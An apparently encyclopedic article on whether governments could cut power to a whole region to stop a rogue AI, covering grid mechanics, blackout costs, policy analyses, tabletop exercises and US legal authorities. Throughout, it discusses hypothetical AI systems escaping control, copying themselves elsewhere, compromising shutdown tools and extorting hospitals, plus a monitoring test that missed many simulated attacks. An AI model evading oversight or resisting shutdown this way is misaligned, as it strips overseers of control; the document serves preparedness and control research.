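# Cutting Power to Whole Regions to Stop AI, and the Measured Costs of Large Blackouts

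## How a power grid works and what it means to cut off a region

Regional disconnection means deliberately cutting electric power to every customer in an area. No government has done this to stop an AI system. A government might consider it after a loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system, if nobody could stop the system at the servers it runs on. Those servers are in data centers, which draw electricity from the same grid as nearby homes and waterworks. Whether a government could cut off the region, and how much harm that would do, depends largely on the grid's physical layout, which determines who can disconnect what and how much else loses power along with the data centers.

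### From the power plant to the customer

A power plant typically generates electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers beside the plant raise this to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts, and transmission lines, the large lines on steel towers, carry the electricity across the country. The high voltage reduces the energy lost in the lines. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the loss in a line grows with the square of the current, and doubling the voltage halves the current for the same amount of power. So a line at twice the voltage loses a quarter as much.

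Near a city, the lines run into substations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How It Works* (2023) says a substation usually contains transformers that change the voltage, circuit breakers (heavy switches that can interrupt a large current), and relays that detect trouble and trip the breakers. Local lines called feeders carry power from the substation to neighborhoods, commonly at 4,000 to 35,000 volts according to IEEE's *Power Grid*, and a small transformer near each house lowers the voltage to 120 or 240. Most North American feeders are radial, meaning that power enters only at the substation end, so opening one breaker there cuts power to everyone on the line. Very large customers take power at higher voltages, some of them directly from the transmission network, and a big data center may have its own substation.

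Different organizations can cut power at each level of the grid. Plant operators can shut down generators. Transmission operators, of which FERC counts about 174 in the United States, can open the breakers on the high-voltage lines. Distribution utilities, which may be companies, city departments or cooperatives, run the local lines and can open the feeders, often by remote control. The grid operator sits above them all, balancing supply and demand and directing the high-voltage network.

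Grid operators have limited control over individual customers. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, owns no power plants. When it needs to cut demand, it gives each utility a number of megawatts to remove, and the utility picks the circuits. ERCOT does not oversee those local plans (ERCOT, *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview*, 2026) or know where the hospitals and other critical customers are (ERCOT, *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply*, 2024). A government that wanted to black out a whole region would have to get its order to every utility there or have the transmission operators cut every line that supplies those utilities. Electricity flows along every available path, so the region would keep drawing power through any line left in service, unless that line overloaded and its own relays disconnected it.

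### Why supply and demand have to match

Grids store little electricity compared with what customers use, so generators have to produce it almost at the moment customers use it. The power that customers draw at a given moment is called the load and is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts).

One is frequency. The current in a grid alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and conventional generators across a grid spin in step with it. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards, treats each such grid as a single large machine and frequency as its speed. The machine slows down when customers draw more power than the plants supply and speeds up when they draw less. The momentum of the spinning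 turbines resists sudden changes, and within a fraction of a second, before human operators step in, devices called governors adjust the force on the turbines.

The other quantity, voltage, is the electrical pressure that drives current through a circuit. Unlike frequency, which is practically the same across a grid, voltage varies from place to place. It tends to fall where lines carry a heavy load and rise where they carry very little.

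Equipment tolerates only a narrow range of frequency and voltage. According to FERC, turbines vibrate and their blades can break when the frequency strays, low voltage damages motors, and high voltage can overcome insulation and cause arcs. Relays disconnect equipment to prevent this damage. *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a briefing by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives the settings in Spain, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Some industrial customers and pumped-storage plants that are drawing power disconnect between 49.8 and 49.0 Hz. Below 49.0 Hz, relays start to cut off ordinary customers, and by 48.0 Hz more than half of the load should be disconnected. Generators must stay connected down to 47.5 Hz but may disconnect immediately below that or above 51.5 Hz. Most solar and wind plants on the 400,000-volt network disconnect after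 about one second at 11 percent above normal voltage.

These settings protect machines, but each disconnection changes the balance on the rest of the grid. According to EPRI, disconnecting customers to stop the frequency from falling can raise the voltage, and high voltage can then trip more power plants. This is called a cascade, a chain of automatic disconnections in which each makes the next more likely, and it can happen faster than any operator can respond. In Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the whole system collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation.

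Suddenly losing customers also disturbs a grid, which matters for anyone planning to cut off a region. Conto (2025), in *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*, describes an early morning in December 2022 when faults near Odessa, Texas, caused the grid to lose about 1,600 MW of load. The frequency jumped to 60.235 Hz and took twelve and a half minutes to settle. In July 2024 the far larger Eastern grid lost a similar amount, about 1,500 MW, but its frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, a fifth of the deviation in Texas. The biggest case so far came on July 22, 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia and data centers drawing about 3,800 MW left the grid almost together. PJM, the grid operator for that part of the eastern United States, brought the balance back within its limits in nine minutes. Texas can tolerate less, and ERCOT's *Results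 of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) finds that a sudden loss of more than 3,200 MW of load there would threaten the stability of the frequency.

### Four kinds of power cut

People use "cutting the power" to mean several quite different events, and arguments about AI and the grid go wrong when the meaning shifts partway through.

The narrowest kind of cutoff disconnects one site. A utility opens the breakers that serve a single data center, and the customers around it keep their power. The data center may keep running on backup power from batteries and generators.

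Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and most of the load stays on throughout. Operators use it when supply falls short, usually rotating the outages between areas so that nobody is off for long. In Texas, smaller utilities aim for outages of 10 to 30 minutes and larger ones for an hour or more. ERCOT's *Existing Load Shed Process* (2021) shows that utilities try to spare circuits with critical customers, but one of those utilities, AEP Texas, warns in its *Load Shed Information* notice that even customers on the critical list aren't guaranteed power. The largest case in American history was in February 2021, when operators in Texas and neighboring states shed 23,418 MW in severe cold to prevent a total blackout, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

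Disconnecting a region cuts power to everyone in it, with no rotation and no spared circuits. Hospitals and water plants lose power along with the data centers, and only customers with their own generators or batteries still have electricity. If operators manage the separation well, the grid outside the region keeps running and can later feed power back in. The closest recent American practice is the safety shutoff, in which a utility turns off lines in dry, windy weather so that they cannot start wildfires. PG&E, a California utility, did this to about 177,000 customers between October 23 and 25, 2019. A much larger shutoff began on October 26 and affected 965,000 customers, probably 3 million people by the estimate in Utility Dive, a trade publication. PG&E finished restoring power on November 1. Even in the larger shutoff, PG&E chose lines by fire risk rather than trying to cut off every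 building in an area, and most of its customers kept power.

An uncontrolled blackout happens when nothing stops a cascade, so nobody chooses which areas lose power. A badly executed regional disconnection could cause one. Some areas may keep power as islands with their own generators, more or less by luck. Where no neighboring grid has power to help, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid from the few plants that can start without outside electricity. ERCOT estimates that recovery from a blackout of the entire Texas grid could take many days or even weeks.

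### An example region

An example region might have 10 million people and an average load of 12 GW, of which data centers draw 2 GW. These round figures describe no actual place, but they are plausible. Portugal has about 11 million people and was drawing about 7.7 GW just before the 2025 blackout, by EPRI's figures. The example region uses more electricity per person, and data centers account for a good part of the difference. The data centers that dropped off the grid in Virginia in July 2026 were drawing nearly twice the example's 2 GW.

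| Kind of cut | What loses grid power in the example region | What still has it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting every data center site | 2 GW, all of it data centers | The other 10 GW, and the grid outside |
| Load shedding of 2 GW | One-sixth of the load at a time, mostly homes and businesses | The other 10 GW, possibly including the data centers |
| Regional disconnection | All 12 GW | Only the grid outside |
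| Uncontrolled blackout | All 12 GW, and perhaps neighboring regions | Any islands that happen to survive |

Disconnecting the region takes 10 GW from other customers to take 2 GW from data centers, a ratio of five to one. Over a full day, the other customers go without 240 gigawatt-hours. In general, if data centers make up a share *s* of the load, the cut removes (1 − *s*)/*s* gigawatts from others for each gigawatt it removes from data centers. The ratio is 19 to one at a share of 5 percent and 1.5 to one at 40 percent. Drawing the boundary more tightly around the data centers lowers the ratio, until the region contains only the sites themselves and the measure becomes the one in the first row of the table.

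Opening only the lines that connect a region to its neighbors may not black it out. Suppose the region generates 9 GW and imports 3 GW. When the lines open, the grid outside has 3 GW too much supply and the region has 3 GW too little. The frequency inside the region falls, and relays start to disconnect customers. If they disconnect enough of them in time, the region stabilizes as an island and keeps running, quite possibly with its data centers still drawing power. An order to cut off the region would therefore also have to cover the power plants inside it, or the feeders.

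Opening all the feeders at once has the opposite problem. If the power plants keep running, the grid suddenly loses 12 GW of load, nearly four times the loss ERCOT considers safe for Texas. Operators would have to disconnect load in steps and reduce generation to match. ERCOT's 2021 load-shedding rule allowed 30 minutes for each block, or longer for blocks above 1,000 MW. At that pace, disconnecting twelve 1,000 MW blocks one after another could take six hours. Utilities could go faster by overlapping the blocks, at more risk to their neighbors.

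### What stops along with the power

Traffic signals, electric trains, elevators, card terminals and filling-station pumps fail at once unless they have batteries or a generator. Medical devices at home, such as oxygen concentrators, also stop or switch to batteries that may last a few hours, which is why ERCOT tells people with critical medical needs to register with their utility and have a backup plan. Mobile phones generally work until the batteries at the masts run down, often within hours. Where water pumps have no generators, pressure drops once the elevated tanks are empty, and sewage pumping fails in much the same way. Hospitals can run until their generators are out of fuel, but fuel deliveries depend on pumps, roads and telephones that are also failing. The order of these failures varies with the size of local batteries and tanks. The Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity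 network*, a British government risk scenario, also includes disruption to telecommunications and to rail, road and air transport. The cut can also reduce the power supply, since gas wells and processing plants need electricity to deliver fuel to gas-fired power stations. FERC and NERC attribute 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production in Texas and its neighbors in February 2021 to power outages, some caused by storm damage and some by the load shedding itself.

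## What analysts have said about cutting power to stop an AI system

There is little serious writing about cutting power to stop an AI system, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes from a small circle, and one of the main authors peer-reviewed another's paper. Most of it covers measures smaller or larger than regional disconnection, such as shutting down one data center or damaging electronics worldwide, so its conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to a region.

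Analysts also define loss of control somewhat differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes any failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that has unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An incident may therefore meet the first definition but fall well short of the second. Somani and colleagues find no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

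### Vermeer's test

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, of the American policy research organization RAND, considered an AI that was likely to spread around the world and that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the U.S. government. He examined three options with global reach that the United States could carry out quickly and alone: nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground; an internet shutdown; and specialized AI programs that would fight the rogue one. He left out cutting power to data centers because it is too local, though he thinks local measures are probably critical to any overall strategy.

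None of the three options looked promising. A single detonation produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse before it reached the computers. Shutting down the internet would require controlling many organizations at once, many of them foreign, and would contain the AI without removing it. The specialized programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

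Vermeer sets a test for using an electromagnetic pulse that also applies to regional disconnection. The measure has to do more harm to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to keep responding. Otherwise a government cripples the computers, telephones and power supply it needs to keep fighting the AI. He mentions the regional option only briefly, saying that authorities who can identify specific targets might cut power to a cluster of data centers or to a region instead of using a pulse.

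Regional disconnection does better than the pulse on the human side of this test. It doesn't have to destroy equipment, no nuclear-armed state would mistake it for an attack, and the rest of the country keeps its electricity and can send help. It does much worse inside the region, where phone service can fail while a data center with generators and fuel is still running. For a time, the blackout would disrupt the people there more than the machines.

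If a region holds a fraction *r* of the computing that an AI system runs on, and a fraction *b* of that continues on backup power, cutting the region's power removes *r*(1 − *b*) of the system's computing. In an example with invented values, the region holds 10 percent of the computing and backup power keeps 90 percent of that running through the first day. The system then loses 1 percent of its computing that day, while 10 million people in the example region lose grid power. The measure would very probably fail against an AI spread around the world, because *r* would be small in any one region. It could work only if most of the system were in one place.

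### The last step on the ladder

The Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University published *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, on October 28, 2026. The paper covers only what American authorities could do about facilities in the United States where leading models are in active use. It considers a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware, and leaves out a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

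Analysts describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented servers in a shared data center. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted version or the servers. Over several weeks, the system gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments from them.

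The authors rank the possible responses in six levels, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nobody notices in time |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the system's accounts |
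| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from networks | Internet and data center companies | Too many private parties, and untested legal authority |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electric grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computing outside U.S. jurisdiction |

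Companies are working on the early steps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders now have to pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Detection remains a weak point. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial.

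The sixth rung matters only if the others fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has compromised the tools meant to control it, or people can't agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the line. They warn against treating these failures as independent, because a hostile system would try to cause them together.

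They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough today. They consider a court order the realistic route if the companies won't act voluntarily, and call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop." They identify five ways it could fail, including trouble locating the hardware, legal and institutional uncertainty, and backup power, which kept data centers running when they lost the grid in two recent events. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) treats the problem as primarily legal and secondarily technical. A new statute would only partly help, because the backup generators would still run.

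The white paper's analysis covers only systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If a system can resume on other computers faster than the authorities can find it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think cutting its power is unlikely to work, and they believe some systems already have this ability.

Their sixth rung disconnects a facility. Disconnecting a whole region would be a seventh, and their scenario gives little reason to go that far. If officials know which building the system is in, the utility can disconnect that building alone. Backup power would undermine both measures, although a regional cut might eventually make it harder to deliver fuel to the generators.

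A regional cut makes more sense when officials know roughly where a system is running but not in which building. One reason to expect this, according to the white paper, is that running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible. But if the suspect sites are small, they probably also make up a small share of the region's load, and the smaller that share, the more power a regional cut takes from other customers for each gigawatt it takes from data centers.

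### How much damage would justify it

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, includes power cuts in a response plan with three classes of containment. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data center. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down clusters of computers or parts of the network. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity. The plan reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity and requires approval at the highest political level. Class 2 would likely affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, a far larger scale than one region. Regional disconnection therefore probably belongs between Class 1 and Class 2, though Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear.

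The proposed rule for choosing a class is proportionality, meaning that the damage that warrants a measure should be of about the same order of magnitude as the damage the measure would do. Vermeer's test instead compares the abilities of the two sides after the cut. If an AI system were causing more deaths than a regional blackout would, but ran mostly outside the region, blacking out the region would be proportionate but would fail Vermeer's test.

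Proportionality alone doesn't account for the chance that the measure works, but a simple expected-value calculation does. Let *L* be the loss if nobody stops the system, *p* the probability of that loss, *e* the chance that the cut prevents it and *C* the cost of the cut. Cutting the power is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is one-half and *e* is one-fifth, the threatened loss has to be more than ten times the cost of the blackout. Nobody has good values for *p* or *L*, but the calculation shows that the loss needed to justify a cut rises quickly as the cut becomes less likely to work.

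Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against a hostile system in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because otherwise it could return with the power. One suggestion is to disable the networks before restoring electricity. Investigators may take time to verify this with high confidence, though, and the length of the blackout would then depend on their progress rather than on how fast operators can restart the grid. Each extra day would probably do more harm than the one before, as water tanks empty and generators run out of fuel.

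### The case for electricity as a layer of control

A more favorable view of electricity as a means of control starts from the physical infrastructure it requires. People can copy a model or smuggle chips across a border, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and slow to replace. It needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, and public authorities or utilities have to approve much of this.

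Physical controls may also fail for different reasons than software does. A hand-operated switch, for example, may still work when the software that manages a data center is compromised. Suppose that software controls fail in 10 percent of emergencies and a power cut fails in 60 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail in only 6 percent, so even a poor backstop prevents four failures in every hundred emergencies. If the power cut fails whenever the software does, it prevents none. The white paper warns about failures that occur together, and the power cut becomes less independent the more a hostile system can influence the people who order it.

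Much of the benefit could come before any emergency. Regulators could require large sites to disclose what kinds of AI they run, which essential services depend on them and how their backup power works before connecting them to the grid. Officials would then know what a power cut would stop and whom it would hurt. In a related proposal, Gruetzemacher says large energy systems should keep a physical shutdown under human control that no cyberattack alone can bypass. On this account, preparing society for outages would make leaders readier to order them and might even deter a hostile AI. The deterrence claim is speculative because it assumes the AI would weigh such threats much as a human adversary would.

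This approach has considerable limits. Electricity is less concentrated than advanced chips, and companies can generate their own. Power controls are weakest against computing that is small, dispersed or abroad. Cutting off a data center may interrupt a hospital or telephone service that relies on the same building, and it may destroy evidence. A government could abuse the authority for censorship or to favor particular companies. Grid operators have no expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous, so another body would have to decide.

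Colgan and colleagues assess the arrangements that exist today, while the favorable case mostly concerns arrangements that governments could build, so the two conflict less than they appear to. The favorable case is also mainly for knowing about individual sites and being able to switch them off. Little of it supports blacking out a region, and good site controls would remove one of the few reasons for doing so.

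### Simulated cabinet meetings

RAND has also simulated a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts filled the rest.

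The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through digital systems worldwide.

Smith and colleagues don't include regional power cuts among the options they describe. The players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure so they could protect it from the AI by taking it offline first. In all four runs they questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of networked machines, and they wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones. They asked for estimates of the side effects of emergency measures, and for shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic harm to residents. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse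 weapons, and regional disconnection would fall somewhere in that range.

The players' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but thought a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. In either case, they considered it worthwhile to isolate data centers that might be compromised. A regional blackout probably would not be worthwhile in both cases, because if the attacker were a foreign military, the government would have weakened its own country while it was under attack.

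Four runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave, and a scenario in which the AI has already spread worldwide makes any local measure look weak. The requests are still informative because people with relevant experience wanted plans and cost estimates that they didn't have. Lawmakers who want AI kill switches face a similar gap. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

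Officials can use the records of past blackouts, the law, and the behavior of data centers during grid failures to help answer three questions: whether anyone can lawfully order a region's power cut off quickly enough to matter, whether the cut would stop the computers, and how many people would die and how much money would be lost. They can't use the blackout records to judge how dangerous a particular AI system is.

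## Who has the legal power to order electricity cut off

American, European and British law all give officials emergency powers over electricity. But legislators wrote most of these powers for shortages, and an AI emergency could arise with no shortage and no damage to the grid. The grounds on which officials may act therefore matter as much as what they may order.

| General law | Who decides | Grounds for acting | Would it cover an AI emergency that leaves the grid unharmed? |
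|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c), Federal Power Act (U.S.) | Secretary of Energy | War, or an emergency in electricity supply | Very doubtful |
| Section 215A, Federal Power Act (U.S.) | President, then Secretary of Energy | An attack or solar storm that threatens the grid | No |
| Risk-preparedness regulation and emergency network code (EU) | National authorities and grid operators | Electricity shortage or an unstable grid | No |
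| Energy Act 1976 (UK) | Ministers, after an Order in Council | An emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies | Probably not |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | A threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Probably yes |

### A power to keep electricity flowing

Congress passed section 202(c) in 1935 and has not changed its main wording since. The Secretary of Energy can use it during a war or after determining that an emergency exists. The listed grounds for an emergency are a sudden rise in demand; a shortage of electricity, power plants, lines, or fuel or water for the plants; and "other causes." The Secretary can then order the temporary connections between facilities, and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy," that will best meet the emergency and serve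 the public interest.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, this gives the department broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system runs. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it. Other orders have no fixed maximum length. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the department needed to use this authority for only four hours on each of two days. In Virginia, its repeated renewals allowed two coal units to exceed their mercury limits for almost 21 months in all.

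The department has almost always used this power to get more electricity to customers, though the description makes it sound broad enough to black out a region. From 2000 to October 1, 2026, it issued orders for 39 events, 23 of which were storms, heat waves or other weather. Until 2024, the orders either required power plants to run or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. More recently, the department has ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around its lines and grid operators to call on customers' backup generators. The Congressional Research Service notes that no order on the department's website has required a generator to cut its output.

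A government lawyer arguing that the same words let the department stop electricity would start with "delivery." Any order about who receives electricity is also an order about who doesn't, and operators disconnect customers in every serious shortage. "Other causes" is open-ended, so the Secretary could name the AI system as the cause and determine that the best delivery to the region is temporarily no electricity.

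This argument fits the text poorly. The Secretary can *require* connections, generation and delivery, and reading a power to require delivery as a power to forbid it would be strange. Every specific ground on the list also concerns a shortage, and courts commonly read a vague phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. The history also weakens the argument. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how the federal government limited energy use in the First World War under a separate law passed in 1917. The agency that carried out the law banned heating in certain buildings on Mondays and discouraged pleasure driving on Sundays. When another wartime board wanted the president to have central control over electric infrastructure, it asked Congress for a bill, which Congress didn't pass.

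The argument is stronger if the AI system is damaging the power supply, for example by taking over power plants in one region and using them to destabilize the grid. The shortage would then be real or imminent, and disconnecting the region could keep electricity flowing everywhere else. In a declared war, the Secretary wouldn't need to find a shortage, but the order would still have to be limited to actions the section allows.

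### The Campbell coal plant

Until 2025, the department used section 202(c) only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked for help. On May 23, 2025, it issued its first order on its own initiative, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. The order required Consumers Energy to keep open the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, a coal plant of about 1,500 MW that the company had planned to close at the end of the month. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure and the company's plan to replace the electricity. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and within months its losses passed $100 million.

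The department renewed the order about every three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the August 2025 renewal cited shortages of electricity and generating facilities in parts of the Midwest "and other causes." Similar orders followed for aging plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida, apparently without a request from local grid operators.

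Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The department argued that the Act gives the Secretary broad emergency authority to prevent plants from closing (Goldberg, 2026, *Coal Plant Order Was Right Call, Energy Dept. Tells DC Circ*). At the hearing in May 2026, the government's lawyers went further, arguing that the administration alone decides whether an energy emergency exists, according to Inside Climate News.

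The D.C. Circuit's judges disagreed in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided on September 11. They held that the department can use section 202(c) when it finds that a lack of electricity could do serious harm and that federal officials, rather than the states, have to act at once. They relied partly on the order of the statute. Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets federal regulators compel connections and sales when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes after both, which the judges took as a sign that Congress meant it as a last resort. They also feared that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions," as quoted in Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026).

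The plant stayed open despite the department's defeat. In November the department issued its seventh Campbell order, and the owner said it had spent more than $300 million on keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A coalition led by West Virginia had meanwhile asked the full court to revisit the decision, arguing that it limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Howland (2026) reported on December 8 that the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling had also failed (*DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

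### Wide discretion, or a precedent against it

One reading of this history is that the Secretary can do nearly anything for a while. Nearly 16 months passed between the first Campbell order and the ruling against it, and the plant stayed open throughout. A regional blackout ordered to stop an AI system might last a few days, so if the utilities obeyed, the power could be back on long before any court decided whether the order was lawful. A 2025 executive order also directs the department to streamline emergency orders when a grid operator forecasts that an interruption of supply is necessary to prevent a complete grid failure.

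But the department's order worked at Campbell because the owner, Consumers Energy, complied. The company had reason to expect reimbursement, and it joined the lawsuit to protect its right to recover its costs from ratepayers. A utility told to black out 10 million people would have to weigh deaths among its customers, and its lawyers could now cite an appeals court ruling. Courts also don't always take 16 months. They can suspend an order within days, sometimes hours, when the harm is immediate and irreversible, as it would be in a blackout.

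The ruling would also be a problem for the government on the merits. An AI emergency might easily meet the half of the test that calls for federal rather than state action, because one state can do little about a system running in several. The other half requires a risk of harm from inadequate electricity. Unless the AI system threatened the power supply, that risk would not exist until the government cut the power.

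The ruling makes it unlikely that using section 202(c) this way would survive a legal challenge. But it was the first decision in a group of cases, and another appeals court could read the section more broadly. Congress could also change the text, but the two bills described by the Congressional Research Service would narrow it. One would limit the department's discretion over when to issue orders, especially those that delay plant closures. The other would confine the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, and would make every order expire after 90 days.

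### A power to defend the grid

Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The Secretary of Energy can't use it until the President has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. The definition covers physical attacks, malicious acts using electronic communication, electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by solar activity. An imminent danger of one of these events is enough, but the event must threaten the reliability of the grid.

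An AI system that broke into utilities' control rooms would probably qualify, although lawyers might argue over whether software can commit a "malicious" act. A system that extorted money from hospitals or helped someone build a biological weapon would not qualify, even if it endangered many lives.

If the President declares an emergency, this section comes closer than 202(c) to authorizing a regional disconnection. The Secretary can order any measure that seems needed to keep critical parts of the grid working reliably or restore them. That purpose doesn't require keeping the power on for everyone, and cutting off the region from which an attack is coming could protect the rest of the grid. Each order lasts at most 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President confirms in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary.

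The department's procedural rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2018, describes how an order would be issued. An internal council under the Deputy Secretary meets, if practicable, and recommends measures. The Secretary consults state agencies, the nuclear regulator and industry bodies as far as time allows, then issues the order. The order can go to NERC, to the regional bodies that enforce reliability standards, or to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. A company that finds the order unclear or technically infeasible can seek immediate clarification. During the drafting, one commenter wanted an industry council to vet each order first, but the department refused because it wanted to keep its flexibility.

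The rule's definition of the bulk-power system excludes local distribution. The Secretary could therefore order transmission operators to disconnect the high-voltage lines but perhaps couldn't order a city utility to disconnect its neighborhood feeders. The region might then keep running on its own power plants unless the order also covered them.

Both sections give some financial protection to companies that carry out orders. Under 202(c), federal regulators can decide who compensates whom if the affected companies can't agree on terms, and a plant that exceeds environmental limits because of an order isn't in violation. Section 215A has rules on recovering costs and an exemption from liability. Neither section sets up a compensation scheme for customers who lose power, so a shop owner whose food spoiled, or the family of someone who died when a ventilator stopped, would need another legal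 basis for a claim.

### Other federal powers, governors and courts

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the President direct private industry for national defense. According to the Mercatus Center, the law's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security and emergency preparedness. An AI emergency could plausibly qualify. The President can put government contracts ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities." In principle, the government might try to use this power to allocate electricity away from data centers.

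Using the Defense Production Act to cut off electricity would be very aggressive. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that no government has used the Act's allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used its power over contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators rather than to stop anything. Critics have argued that the Act is about production and can't support restrictions. The institute considers that argument legally dubious, but it was defending a requirement to report information, which is far less drastic than a blackout. The institute also wrote that the Act was due to expire in September 2025. Officials evidently still considered it usable in February 2026, when the Defense Secretary threatened to invoke it against the AI company Anthropic, according to an excerpt in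 The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The institute counts it among the more promising laws for overseeing AI, and it might help against a foreign company's system running on rented American servers. It is poorly suited to an American company's system, and freezing transactions is an indirect way to cut off electricity.

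Officials have already used a much quicker way to switch off a model than cutting its electricity. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce was probably using export controls, which let it impose a license requirement by letter without the usual rulemaking. It is far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export, but the company complied without first disputing the point. Such an order works only if the developer is willing to obey and still controls the model.

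Colgan and colleagues found that nobody, including state officials, could lawfully cut the power quickly, even though states have regulated the power plants within their borders for almost a century. Heatmap attributes this to rules written by people who never imagined that an industrial facility might need to be disconnected urgently, or that something happening inside a computing center could hurt people thousands of miles away. A governor's authority also ends at the state line, while a grid region often covers several states.

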